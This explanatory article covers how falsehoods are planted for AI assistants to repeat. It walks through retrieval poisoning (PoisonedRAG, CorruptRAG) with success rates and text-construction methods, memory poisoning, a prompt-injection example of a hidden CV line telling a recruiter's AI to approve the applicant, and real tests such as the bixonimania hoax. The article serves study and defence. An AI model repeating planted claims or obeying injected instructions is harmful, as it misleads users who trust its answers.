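# Planted falsehoods that AI assistants repeat as confirmed fact

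## How a planted claim becomes an assistant's answer

A planted claim is a falsehood that someone deliberately places where an AI assistant is likely to read it. "Assistant" here means any chatbot or AI search summary that answers questions in its own words, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews. People who plant claims include sellers, propagandists and occasionally researchers, some of whom made up a disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They don't have to persuade readers directly, because the assistant repeats the falsehood as its own answer and readers assume the assistant checked it.

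Suppose a firm wants to damage a competitor's electric kettle, the Velkar K4. (This example is fictitious.) The firm puts up a web page, made to look like a consumer-safety site, which says that Velkar recalled the K4 in March because the handle can come loose over boiling water. No such recall took place. Someone from the firm then comments on a video review that people should look up the K4 recall. A woman who owns the kettle asks an assistant about it, and the assistant repeats the page's claim. She now counts two sources, the comment and the assistant, but she has no independent confirmation because both lead back to the same firm.

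Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the text-predicting system inside an assistant.) A fraudster invents a supplement, names it "Ulvexa", a word that no web page yet mentions, and praises it in a forum for parents. A parent who then asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe believes they are doing their own research, although the fraudster supplied the search term.

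What scholars of propaganda call information laundering is older than AI. A claim from a disreputable source passes through blogs, social networks and search engines until a respected outlet carries it and its origin is no longer visible, much as criminals pass money through honest businesses. An assistant can do in one step what used to take several intermediaries.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI authority laundering" for attacks in which a model honestly reports false information that an attacker has fed it. They study subtly altered images, but the idea also applies to text. They also point out that a model with no reputation for honesty has no authority for an attacker to exploit. This seems to imply that the better assistants get at answering ordinary questions, the more credibility they lend to any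 falsehood they repeat.

### Four places to plant a claim

A language model's output depends on the parameters it learned in training and on its context, which is all the text it has available when it writes. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the system has fetched, and stored memory. This gives someone four ways to plant a falsehood.

A planted claim can first reach a model during training. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and Google says in its guidance for website owners that the models behind its search features learn patterns from publicly accessible pages. If enough pages about the kettle recall get into the training text, a model might later mention the recall without searching, and it would have no source to link to.

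The second way a planted claim can reach an assistant's answer is through the documents the assistant fetches. An assistant may search the open web or a private collection, such as the product manuals used by a retailer's support bot. Adding false documents to either is called retrieval poisoning. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists several routes: a malicious edit to Wikipedia, a fake news site, or an insider with access to a company's files.

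The third route is the conversation itself. If the kettle's owner asks "Why did Velkar recall the K4?", her question presupposes the recall, and an assistant that simply answers it has accepted the falsehood. Text she pastes in can also introduce the falsehood.

Stored memory, the fourth, consists of notes that an assistant keeps about a user and rereads in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Other people write much of what arrives in an inbox, so ChatGPT could end up drawing on an email about the recall. Memory also makes a falsehood last. Karunanidhi (2026) writes in *Utility Under Attack* that a false statement the system accepts once comes back in every future session that matches it.

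Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese trade in AI recommendations, quotes a nearly identical list from Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology: training memory, search results, knowledge bases and the current context. Lian is wary of the popular word "brainwashing" because in most cases the attacker has placed doctored material among the model's sources, and the model has formed no belief.

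### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant first fetches documents relevant to the question and then writes its answer from them. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training stops at some date and because a model invents less when it has a text to work from.

1. The owner types a question: "Is the Velkar K4 safe to use?"

2. The assistant turns the question into searches, often with different words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, may send more specific ones after seeing the first results, and may use saved memories in wording them. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. So the owner's question might go out as "Velkar K4 recall" and "Velkar K4 handle fault", even though she mentioned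 neither, and the planted page needs to match only one of them.

3. A component called the retriever ranks the available texts. In the standard design that Zou and colleagues describe, one encoder turns the question Q into a list of numbers (a vector) and another does the same for each text T. The score is s(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the encoders and sim measures how close the two vectors lie. The k texts with the highest scores go forward. This score measures relevance, and a false statement about the K4's safety is exactly as relevant as a true one. Web search adds other signals; Google says its AI features rest on its core ranking and quality systems.

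4. The system places the top passages in the context next to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

5. The assistant attaches links to pages that support the answer. Here the link leads to the planted page, which does support the answer. The citation is accurate, and the recall is still fictitious.

### The chain of conditions

The kettle firm succeeds only if five things happen in order: someone publishes the claim, the assistant fetches it or has already learned it, the model bases its answer on it, the answer doesn't show how weak the source is, and the reader believes the answer.

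Anyone can publish a page, but getting an assistant to fetch it is harder. The planted text has to be among the k passages that the retriever selects, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. Competition from other pages matters a great deal. The kettle firm's false recall claim faces little, because nobody writes pages to announce that a kettle has *not* been recalled. A topic with few or no reliable pages is called a data void, and any page published there dominates the results. Guerra and colleagues built 56 data voids, published a single page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in the response in 31% of all conditions, and in 42.3% when it was on a site that search engines index automatically or that the experimenters had submitted for indexing by hand.

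Next, the model has to base its answer on the planted text it has fetched. Zou and colleagues call this the generation condition, and they test it by checking whether the model gives the attacker's answer when the planted text is the only passage in the context. They reason that a text that produces this answer by itself is also more likely to produce it alongside other passages. In a data void, the planted text may well be the only relevant passage fetched, or one of very few. An official notice from Velkar among the fetched passages would make it harder for the firm to get its claim repeated.

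The fourth condition concerns what the reader can see. On an ordinary results page, the kettle's owner would have found one unfamiliar safety site, perhaps a few shops, and nothing from the manufacturer or a regulator. That odd mix is itself a warning, but someone who reads only an assistant's fluent paragraph doesn't see it. Guerra and colleagues distinguish content that an answer cites (the claim appears with a link), content that it uses (the claim without the link) and pages that it merely lists (the link without the claim). Cited pages made up 28.6 of the 31 percentage points, so missing links were rarely the problem. Readers more often lacked any sign that they should doubt the claim, since only 26.8% of the cited or used content came with a warning.

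Stored memory can remove doubt even earlier. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that condense conversations into lists of remembered facts. Both turned a tentative remark into a flat assertion. For example, "Someone mentioned that Velkar may have recalled the K4" would become "Velkar recalled the K4". Models that later read such notes responded mainly to how confident the wording was and much less to the attached source.

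In the last step, the user comes to believe the claim. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which models argued with participants for or against conspiracy theories. When the models were allowed to lie, the experiments found no consistent advantage for the truth, and participants rated the misleading models as more informative and more collaborative. More encouragingly, arguing for a conspiracy barely changed the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, and instructing the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to mislead. That instruction may not help much with planted claims, though, because it only restrains a model that has a reason to treat a statement as false, and a model that has just fetched a page about the kettle recall may have none.

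Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to look for important information in more than one place, and OpenAI suggests opening the cited source to see whether it supports the answer. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither is enough for the kettle's owner. If she opens the link, she finds the planted page, which matches the assistant's answer. If she asks a second assistant, it may fetch the same page. To find out that there was no recall, she has to ask someone who would know, such as Velkar or the safety regulator.

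The chance that the whole attack works on a given reader is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the firm publishes its page and each of the four remaining steps has a 70% chance of success, the attack works about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This matters when comparing published results, since most experiments assume that some of the steps succeed. Laboratory studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues measure this rate but assume that the attacker can get texts into the collection. Guerra and colleagues publish real pages, but they assume that the user already has the attacker's search term, and they don't measure what happens after the content appears in a response. The conspiracy experiments begin with a model that is already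 making the false case. None of these percentages estimates how many people end up believing a planted claim.

### Three things that look similar

Assistants also make errors that nobody planted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the statistical objective of a model's initial training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Errors are especially likely for facts that the model has seen only once: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the untuned model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. If the assistant had invented the kettle recall, asking again might well have produced a different month or a different fault. Every assistant that fetches the planted page repeats the same month and the same loose handle, which makes the recall look better supported than an invention. Developers adopted RAG partly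 to prevent invention, but RAG is also how the kettle firm's page reaches the assistant.

Security specialists are more likely to confuse planted claims with prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a model treats as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no direct access to the system and relies on it to process the text. A hidden line on the kettle firm's page ordering assistants to recommend the firm's own kettle would also be prompt injection. The page as described contains a false claim about a handle but no instructions to the assistant.

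Defences against planted instructions may miss planted falsehoods, because a filter can look for text that tells the model what to do, but a false sentence contains no such signal. When Karunanidhi tested both kinds of text on the same screening system, it caught about 83% of indirect prompt injections but refused none of 360 false memories. One of those memories stated that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20, and the filter could have caught it only if it already had the correct number. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector of injected instructions. After training, its score on passages that were merely false fell from 14.3% to 0.7%, apparently because the training had specialised it for commands. Attackers can put a command and a falsehood on the same page, but Google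 DeepMind researchers still distinguish them in their classification of attacks on AI agents, which, according to The Decoder, has separate classes for slanted content and poisoned memory.

Planted claims differ from propaganda written with AI. A propaganda campaign may use a model to draft a thousand posts cheaply for people to read, while a planted claim is meant for an AI assistant to read and may be written entirely by a person. The same material can serve both purposes, and it is hard to tell from a web page whom its author hoped to reach. This is one reason people disagree about the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites.

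## Poisoned document collections and why models follow them

A document collection is the easiest to study of the four places to plant a claim. A researcher can take a public collection, add false passages, ask the matching questions and count the wrong answers. Most of this work follows the setup of PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues.

### The attack in formal terms

Call the collection D, and let k be the number of passages that the retriever hands to the model. The attacker picks M questions and chooses a false answer for each. For the question Q = "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", Zou and colleagues give the example R = "Tim Cook". The attacker writes N texts for every question and adds the whole set, Γ, to the collection. E(Q; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k highest-scoring passages in the enlarged collection. The attacker then wants to choose Γ so that the equation

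LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

holds for as many of the M questions as possible. The share for which it holds is the attack success rate.

This attacker can't read the collection, inspect the language model, or even send the model a question. In the "black-box" setting they also have no access to the retriever, while in the "white-box" setting they have its parameters. The white-box setting is plausible when a developer uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA does by default in its ChatRTX software.

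The attacker can't solve this problem directly because they can't see most of the system. Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that each planted text P should meet, the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

The planted text P must be among the k passages retrieved for the question Q, or P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). A single planted text is retrieved if its similarity score s(Q, P) is higher than that of the passage that would otherwise rank k-th, even if some genuine passages score higher. A large collection doesn't necessarily make this harder, because a million passages about football won't outrank a planted text about OpenAI on a question about OpenAI.

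The generation condition, LLM(Q, {P}) = R, requires the model to answer question Q with the false answer R when P is the only passage it is given. This is a proxy for the attacker's actual goal, which is to get R when P appears among other passages.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such texts, the retriever fetched all of them, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions. Short passages asserting the false answer succeeded on 69%, although the retriever fetched only 48% of them. The researchers therefore joined two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the text retrieved and I asserts the false answer. In the black-box setting, S is simply the question, which makes the text closely resemble the user's query. The retriever fetched 96% of the joined texts, and the attack succeeded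 97% of the time.

One text can meet both conditions because the retriever and the model use it differently. The retriever only compares the text's overall meaning with the question's. The model uses the text to find an answer, and a question at the top doesn't contradict the answer below it, just as in an FAQ entry. Zou and colleagues suspect that repeating the question even makes the model more likely to give the false answer.

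An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also swap words in S to raise the score. This often turns S into gibberish, and it gained little, since the success rate on the same questions was again 97% with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers.

### Five texts among millions

Those figures come from Natural Questions, a standard test set with a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Zou and colleagues also used HotpotQA (5.2 million passages, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million, from web pages found through Bing). From each set they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The retriever fetched five passages for each question. The black-box attack succeeded against PaLM 2 on 97% of the Natural Questions questions, 99% of HotpotQA and 91% of MS-MARCO. Against GPT-4, the success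 rates were 97%, 93% and 92%, and across all eight models tested the rate never fell below 88%.

The attack planted five texts in a collection of millions. The retriever passed only five passages to the model, and nearly all of them were planted. The experiment shows convincingly that a retriever can be made to select planted texts, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model weighs a false passage against a true one, because the model saw little besides planted text.

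The automated count also slightly overstated the attack's success. A program scored a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the response. When the researchers checked by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. In one case the planted text said that John Williams had written the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". The program counted GPT-4's response as a success because it repeated this claim, even though it added that in our reality the composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber.

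The attacks succeeded less often in harder set-ups, but they still worked. With 21 million passages from the whole English Wikipedia, the black-box attack still had a 95% success rate on the Natural Questions items. Against an agent that searches in several steps, its success rates were 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets. These results are dated, since PaLM 2 is no longer available and GPT-4 is several generations old.

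### A worked example with k = 5

Suppose a retailer's support bot reads the retailer's help pages and the questions and answers that customers post. The firm that made up the kettle recall also posts among the customers. A customer asks the bot, "Did Velkar recall the K4?"

Without the firm's posts, the five best-scoring passages might be Velkar's safety statement, which says there is no recall (0.84), the guarantee terms (0.71), the cleaning instructions (0.66), the specifications (0.64) and the returns policy (0.60). These scores are invented, but it is typical that all five passages are about the kettle and only the safety statement answers the question.

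Now the firm adds one post that scores 0.91, which ranks first and pushes out the returns policy. Only one of the four remaining genuine passages mentions recalls, so the model has one passage supporting the false claim and one against it. If the firm adds three posts, scoring 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88, the model gets all three along with the safety statement and the guarantee terms. If it adds five posts that all score above 0.84, they push out the safety statement too, and the model gets only the false claim.

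Zou and colleagues tested each of these stages by fixing how many of the five passages were planted. The table shows the share of questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer in the black-box setting.

| Planted passages | Genuine passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 3 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
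| 4 | 1 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

If the retailer's bot behaved like the Natural Questions system, a single post would make it answer "Yes, Velkar recalled the K4 in March" about half the time. The rest of the time, it would mostly answer from the safety statement. With three posts, it would give the false answer 84% of the time, and with five, almost always.

The top row also shows that the generation condition is a weak stand-in for testing a passage alongside genuine ones. The attackers had written each passage to produce the false answer by itself, but when it appeared with four genuine passages, it did so only about half the time.

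### One text per question

Posting five coordinated falsehoods about one kettle takes effort and might attract attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to PoisonedRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and propose CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one text per question. To see how much correct evidence a planted text competes with, they first counted how many of the top five passages supported the correct answer for each of 50 Natural Questions items. For most questions, fewer than three did.

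CorruptRAG assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is usually easy to find out. The planted text presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest information and the correct answer as outdated. This gives the model an explanation for why other documents disagree. In the kettle example, the post would say that older pages still call the K4 safe, and Velkar's safety statement would then look like one of them.

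CorruptRAG has two versions. CorruptRAG-AS fills in a fixed template. CorruptRAG-AK uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary encyclopedic prose, which is meant to affect answers to related questions as well. On Natural Questions, a single AK text succeeded 94% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 95% with GPT-4o mini, 85% with GPT-4o and 93% with GPT-4 Turbo. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one text, it succeeded 54%, 69%, 52% and 58% of the time on the same models. CorruptRAG's success rates changed little when the system fetched 30 passages instead of five.

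Both attacks put the question at the start of the planted text, so retrieval can't explain the gap in their effectiveness. The gap comes from the rest of the text, which is far more effective when it discredits competing passages than when it simply contradicts them.

### Do newer models resist better?

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared 13 attacks under common conditions, with GPT-4o mini as the default model. The black-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, down from 97% in the original PoisonedRAG study. They attribute the drop to the change of model.

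They then expanded the collection with more texts that supported the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% after a medium-sized addition and to 3% after a large one. CorruptRAG-AK kept more of its success, with its rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. (These results must come from five planted texts per question, not one, because the benchmark's retrieval scores are arithmetically impossible otherwise.) In the original collection, most questions had just one correct passage among the top five. Much of the early attacks' success therefore depended on how little the test collections contained about each question.

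The benchmark also compared ten models from the generation of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All were vulnerable, but Claude resisted markedly better than the rest.

The most recent of these experiments is *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 921 items from Natural Questions. Korn kept only questions for which the retriever could find a correct passage, so the model always had accurate text to compare with the planted text. Each question had one planted text, in two versions with the same false answer. One was a plain encyclopedia-style passage, and the other was a CorruptRAG-AK text.

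Korn gave these texts to four systems built around the same model. The simple pipeline fetches ten passages once and answers. The agentic system can search repeatedly, reword its queries and look for corroborating sources. In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue. The recursive system works through about 2,600 passages, writing code to filter and compare them. The table includes only questions that each system answered correctly when nothing was planted.

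| System | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG-AK text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The first row shows the effects of both the retrieval and generation conditions. The retriever fetched the plain passage for only about 61.5% of questions, and when it did, the simple pipeline gave the false answer 49.3% of the time, which works out to about 30% of all questions. The retriever fetched the CorruptRAG text for practically every question. So of the 51 points between the two versions, roughly 19 come from better retrieval and 33 from the model giving the false answer more often once it reads the text.

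The simple pipeline gave the correct answer and pointed out that the CorruptRAG text contradicted it in at most 7.5% of cases. Another model classified the answers, and a check against human labels suggested that it counted about twice as many of these cases as it should have, so the true figure may be nearer 4%.

The better results in the lower rows should be interpreted with caution. The recursive system reads so many genuine passages that the planted one may have little influence, and Korn's design can't distinguish this from better reasoning. The debate system often gave no definite answer, even when nothing was planted. Korn's version of it also differs from the original.

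On this evidence, stronger models don't reliably resist poisoned documents better. GPT-4o resisted CorruptRAG a little better than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4 Turbo did no better than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5-mini is more capable than any of them, yet it still gave the attacker's answer to four questions in five when it worked in a simple pipeline. Claude's results suggest that some models are harder to mislead for reasons other than general ability. Korn's table, which has the same model in every row, shows that the design of the surrounding system can also make a large difference. GPT-5-mini is a small model, well behind the strongest assistants of late 2026, so these percentages aren't estimates for those assistants.

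### Why a model follows the fetched text

Models follow poisoned documents partly because developers instruct them to rely on the text they are given. The prompt in the PoisonedRAG experiments told the model to answer briefly from the supplied passages and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. This is a reasonable instruction, since a support bot that answered from its training data instead of the current manual could give users outdated answers.

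The developer wants the model to accept genuine updates and reject false ones, but the two can read exactly alike. If Velkar did recall the K4 tomorrow, it would also say in its notice that earlier safety information was out of date. CorruptRAG imitates that kind of notice.

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when retrieved text disagrees with what a model learned in training. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) write that several studies from 2021 to 2023 found that models largely accept the retrieved text. Those studies mostly used uncontroversial factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, for which one might have expected models to rely more on their training.

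What a model learned in training does sometimes override a planted text. One of the PoisonedRAG texts was meant to convince GPT-3.5 that the ion CH3COO⁻ is called sulfate. The text mentioned in passing that people usually call it acetate, and the model answered "acetate". Zou and colleagues list this as a typical way the attack fails, in which the planted text contains the correct answer and the model picks it out. CorruptRAG texts also contain the correct answer, but they label it as wrong, which may be why they don't fail in the same way.

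*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examined models' confidence as well as their answers. Evidence that supported the correct answer raised confidence in every model and dataset tested. Models given conflicting evidence had low confidence, which the study interprets as a sign that they weren't simply adopting it. This is somewhat reassuring, but low confidence helps readers only if the answer expresses it, and Korn's simple pipeline seldom mentioned a conflict.

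Wan and colleagues tested which passage a model follows when two fetched passages disagree. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing each side. They showed a model one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, in both orders, and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers then edited paragraphs to see what changed the win rate.

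Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, which would matter to a careful human reader, had no effect or made a paragraph slightly less convincing. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question worked much better. Opening with a sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the sentence contained no evidence.

This helps explain why poisoning works so well. Relevance gets a planted text past the retriever and then makes the model more likely to side with it, so copying the question into the text helps the attacker at both stages. This effect also complicates Korn's result. The CorruptRAG text opens with the question and the plain passage doesn't, so some of the 33 points may come from the repeated question and not from the claim that rival sources are outdated. But the claim clearly matters too. Zhang, Chen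 and colleagues compared two attacks that both repeat the question, and CorruptRAG-AK beat PoisonedRAG by 26 points on GPT-4o mini.

The experiment by Wan and colleagues has limits. The models were from 2023, including LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and an early Claude, and were told to use only the supplied text. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models couldn't use them to judge a source. A paragraph's similarity to the question correlated with its win rate in every model except GPT-4, which suggests that stronger models may depend less on relevance. Later evidence on wording is mixed. In Kwon's tests of stored memory, models responded strongly to confident phrasing, whereas Wan and colleagues found that making a web paragraph more confident didn't help it. The materials may explain the difference, since Kwon compared tentative notes with flat assertions, and most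 web pages arguing a case are already fairly assertive.

Asking a model to explain its preference doesn't reliably show why it favors one paragraph over another. When Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing each paragraph was, the ratings bore little relation to which paragraphs the models followed in their answers.

### Who can write to the collection

All these experiments begin with the planted text already in place. How hard it is to get it there depends on the collection.

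Employees and contractors can usually edit a company wiki, and so can anyone who steals one of their passwords. Korn adds two less obvious routes: uploading a document to a shared repository, and tampering with an outside source that the company copies from. An outsider who can't use any of these routes can't plant text, however good it is.

Anyone can edit a public encyclopedia, but a false edit enters a collection only if it survives until someone copies the page. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. This is an estimate of how much an attacker could change, so it doesn't mean that 6.5% of Wikipedia is false or that an attacker could pick exactly the page they need. In their own Wikipedia test, Zou and colleagues inserted the planted texts directly into a 2018 copy instead of editing the live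 site.

How easily someone can poison a support database depends largely on what the bot reads besides official articles. If it also reads reviews, forum posts or old support tickets, any customer can add text to the database, and so can a competitor posing as a customer.

Planted text stays in a document collection until someone removes it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this persistence across queries and sessions as part of knowledge poisoning. The text is also hard to find by accident. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they hadn't targeted, planted texts turned up for 0.3% of them in the black-box setting and changed none of the answers. A retailer could test its bot on hundreds of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong, and the bot could still report a false recall to the next person who asks about the K4.

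### What laboratory set-ups leave out

The attacker in these experiments usually knows the exact question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) point out in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. Real customers word their questions in their own way, but planted texts often work without an exact match. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original texts, the retriever still fetched 93% of them. Zou and colleagues report only 48% for passages without the question, and the figure for Korn's plain passages is 61.5%, probably because the set-ups differ. Even 48% gives an attacker a fair chance. Zou and colleagues also had GPT-4 reword the questions while leaving the planted texts unchanged, which reduced success on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%.

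This kind of attack is a little harder in a conversation. Many assistants rewrite each new question to reflect the earlier conversation, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that this made planted texts less effective, because the rewritten query no longer matched the wording the attacker had prepared for.

Laboratory systems also lack most of the features that production systems add. The simple pipeline doesn't filter out suspicious passages or take a vote among sources, and it ranks passages by similarity alone. These differences probably make the headline rates too high for a carefully built assistant.

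In another respect they may be too low. The test questions are mostly trivia, such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*, and the answers very likely appeared many times in a modern model's training data. Korn acknowledges that this prior knowledge may affect the results. A company's collection is full of facts that no model has seen, such as the length of a guarantee or whom to phone about a faulty kettle. For these, the model has no prior knowledge that could contradict the planted text, and often only one genuine document states the fact.

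Korn intended the plain version of the false passage to represent both attacks and honest mistakes, such as an outdated document or two contradictory versions of a policy. The simple pipeline repeated the error in this version for three in ten questions. An old price list that nobody deleted could mislead a support bot in the same way.

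## Planted web pages and the trade in AI answers

Laboratory attackers insert passages straight into an assistant's collection, but on the open web an attacker has to publish a page and hope that the assistant's search finds it. Since 2024, a medical researcher, a journalist and several teams of computer scientists have tried this on commercial assistants, using claims they had made up.

### The hot-dog champion

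In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent about 20 minutes writing a post for his own website about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating his ranking, though Anthropic's Claude didn't.

Some answers included a warning that the post might be a joke. Germain then wrote in the post that it wasn't satire, and for a while the assistants seemed to take the post more seriously, although anyone can make that claim.

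Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, cites the test as a sign that chatbots aren't hard to fool. That's fair for a question like this one, where Germain's post was probably the only page on the subject. The test can't show what an assistant would do if other pages ranked the same reporters differently. It also doesn't explain Claude's result, since Claude may have found the post and rejected it as unreliable, or never found it.

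### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In the spring of 2024 she published two blog posts about it, followed by two preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). She filled the preprints with signs that they were fake. The lead author and his university don't exist, the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy, and the text states that the whole paper is made up.

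Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were treating bixonimania as real. Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, Gemini advised people to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. An attentive person reading the preprints would have noticed the joke in the acknowledgements. The assistants may not have received that section, because a retriever often passes on only a short extract, such as a passage about symptoms.

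Bixonimania then got into the medical literature. Researchers in India cited one of the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described the condition as an emerging form of dark circles around the eyes. They may have got the reference from an AI tool or found it themselves, but they can't have read the preprint closely. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. Until then, someone checking an assistant's answer could have found a peer-reviewed paper based on the same hoax.

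The assistants' answers were still changing in 2026. In March, ChatGPT called bixonimania probably a made-up or fringe label, then a few days later described it as a proposed subtype of a real condition. Copilot described it as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, but one discussed in papers. OpenAI replied that its current models handle medical information much better than its 2024 models, and Google said that Gemini's early answers came from an older model. Both statements may well be true, but ChatGPT's second answer came from a 2026 model. Nobody can now repeat the experiment under the same name, because a search for bixonimania brings up news reports about the hoax.

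### An invented protocol and ten assistants

Neither of these tests shows how often planting works. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on ten assistants: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six from China.

The team first worked out where to publish. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to each assistant and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of citations in DeepSeek and 70.8% in Baidu's Wenxin, with the other assistants in between. On average, about eight of each assistant's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The team tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms and found low or medium barriers to both registering and posting on 15 of them. Most reviewed new posts within minutes or not at all.

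In April the team published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on nine platforms. The first topic was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The second was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added an invented statistic. The third was an ergonomic keyboard that doesn't exist. Every article contained names or numbers found nowhere else, so that the team could recognise them in an answer.

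Eight of the ten assistants cited the articles about the invented concept within seven days, but only three cited those about programmers and only three cited those about the keyboard. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that the eight included four English-web tools and that articles on the other topics were mostly not cited. Of those four tools, only Perplexity cited an article about programmers, and none cited one about the keyboard.

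The table counts responses from the day an assistant first cited an article on the topic. In each cell, the first figure is the share of responses that linked to one of the articles, and the second is the share that repeated an invented detail. A dash means the assistant cited nothing on that topic all week.

| Assistant | Invented concept | Programmers | Invented keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 100% / 0% | – | – |
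| Grok | 94% / 53% | – | – |
| Doubao | 86% / 66% | – | 26% / 3% |
| Kimi | 65% / 50% | – | – |
| Wenxin | 64% / 48% | 13% / 7% | 13% / 13% |
| Google AI | 45% / 6% | – | – |
| Perplexity | 37% / 0% | 11% / 0% | – |
| ChatGPT | 35% / 10% | – | – |
| Qwen | – | 29% / 6% | 57% / 3% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – |

These figures overstate how effective planting was, because they leave out every day before the first citation. Across the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 responses linked to an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. Some percentages are also based on very few responses. Yuanbao's 100%, for example, is five out of five. The two figures in a cell can also differ widely. Perplexity linked to the concept articles in more than a third of its responses but never repeated their invented details, so a reader would have seen the falsehood only by following the link.

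The keyboard may have done worse than the protocol because of the questions the team asked. Questions about the protocol started with what it was, while those about the keyboard started with which product would suit a situation and moved on to comparisons and whether to buy. Many pages already give advice on ergonomic keyboards, and the planted articles had to compete with them. Novelty alone can't explain the difference, because the keyboard and the protocol were equally new to the web. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause, because the topics also differed in other ways.

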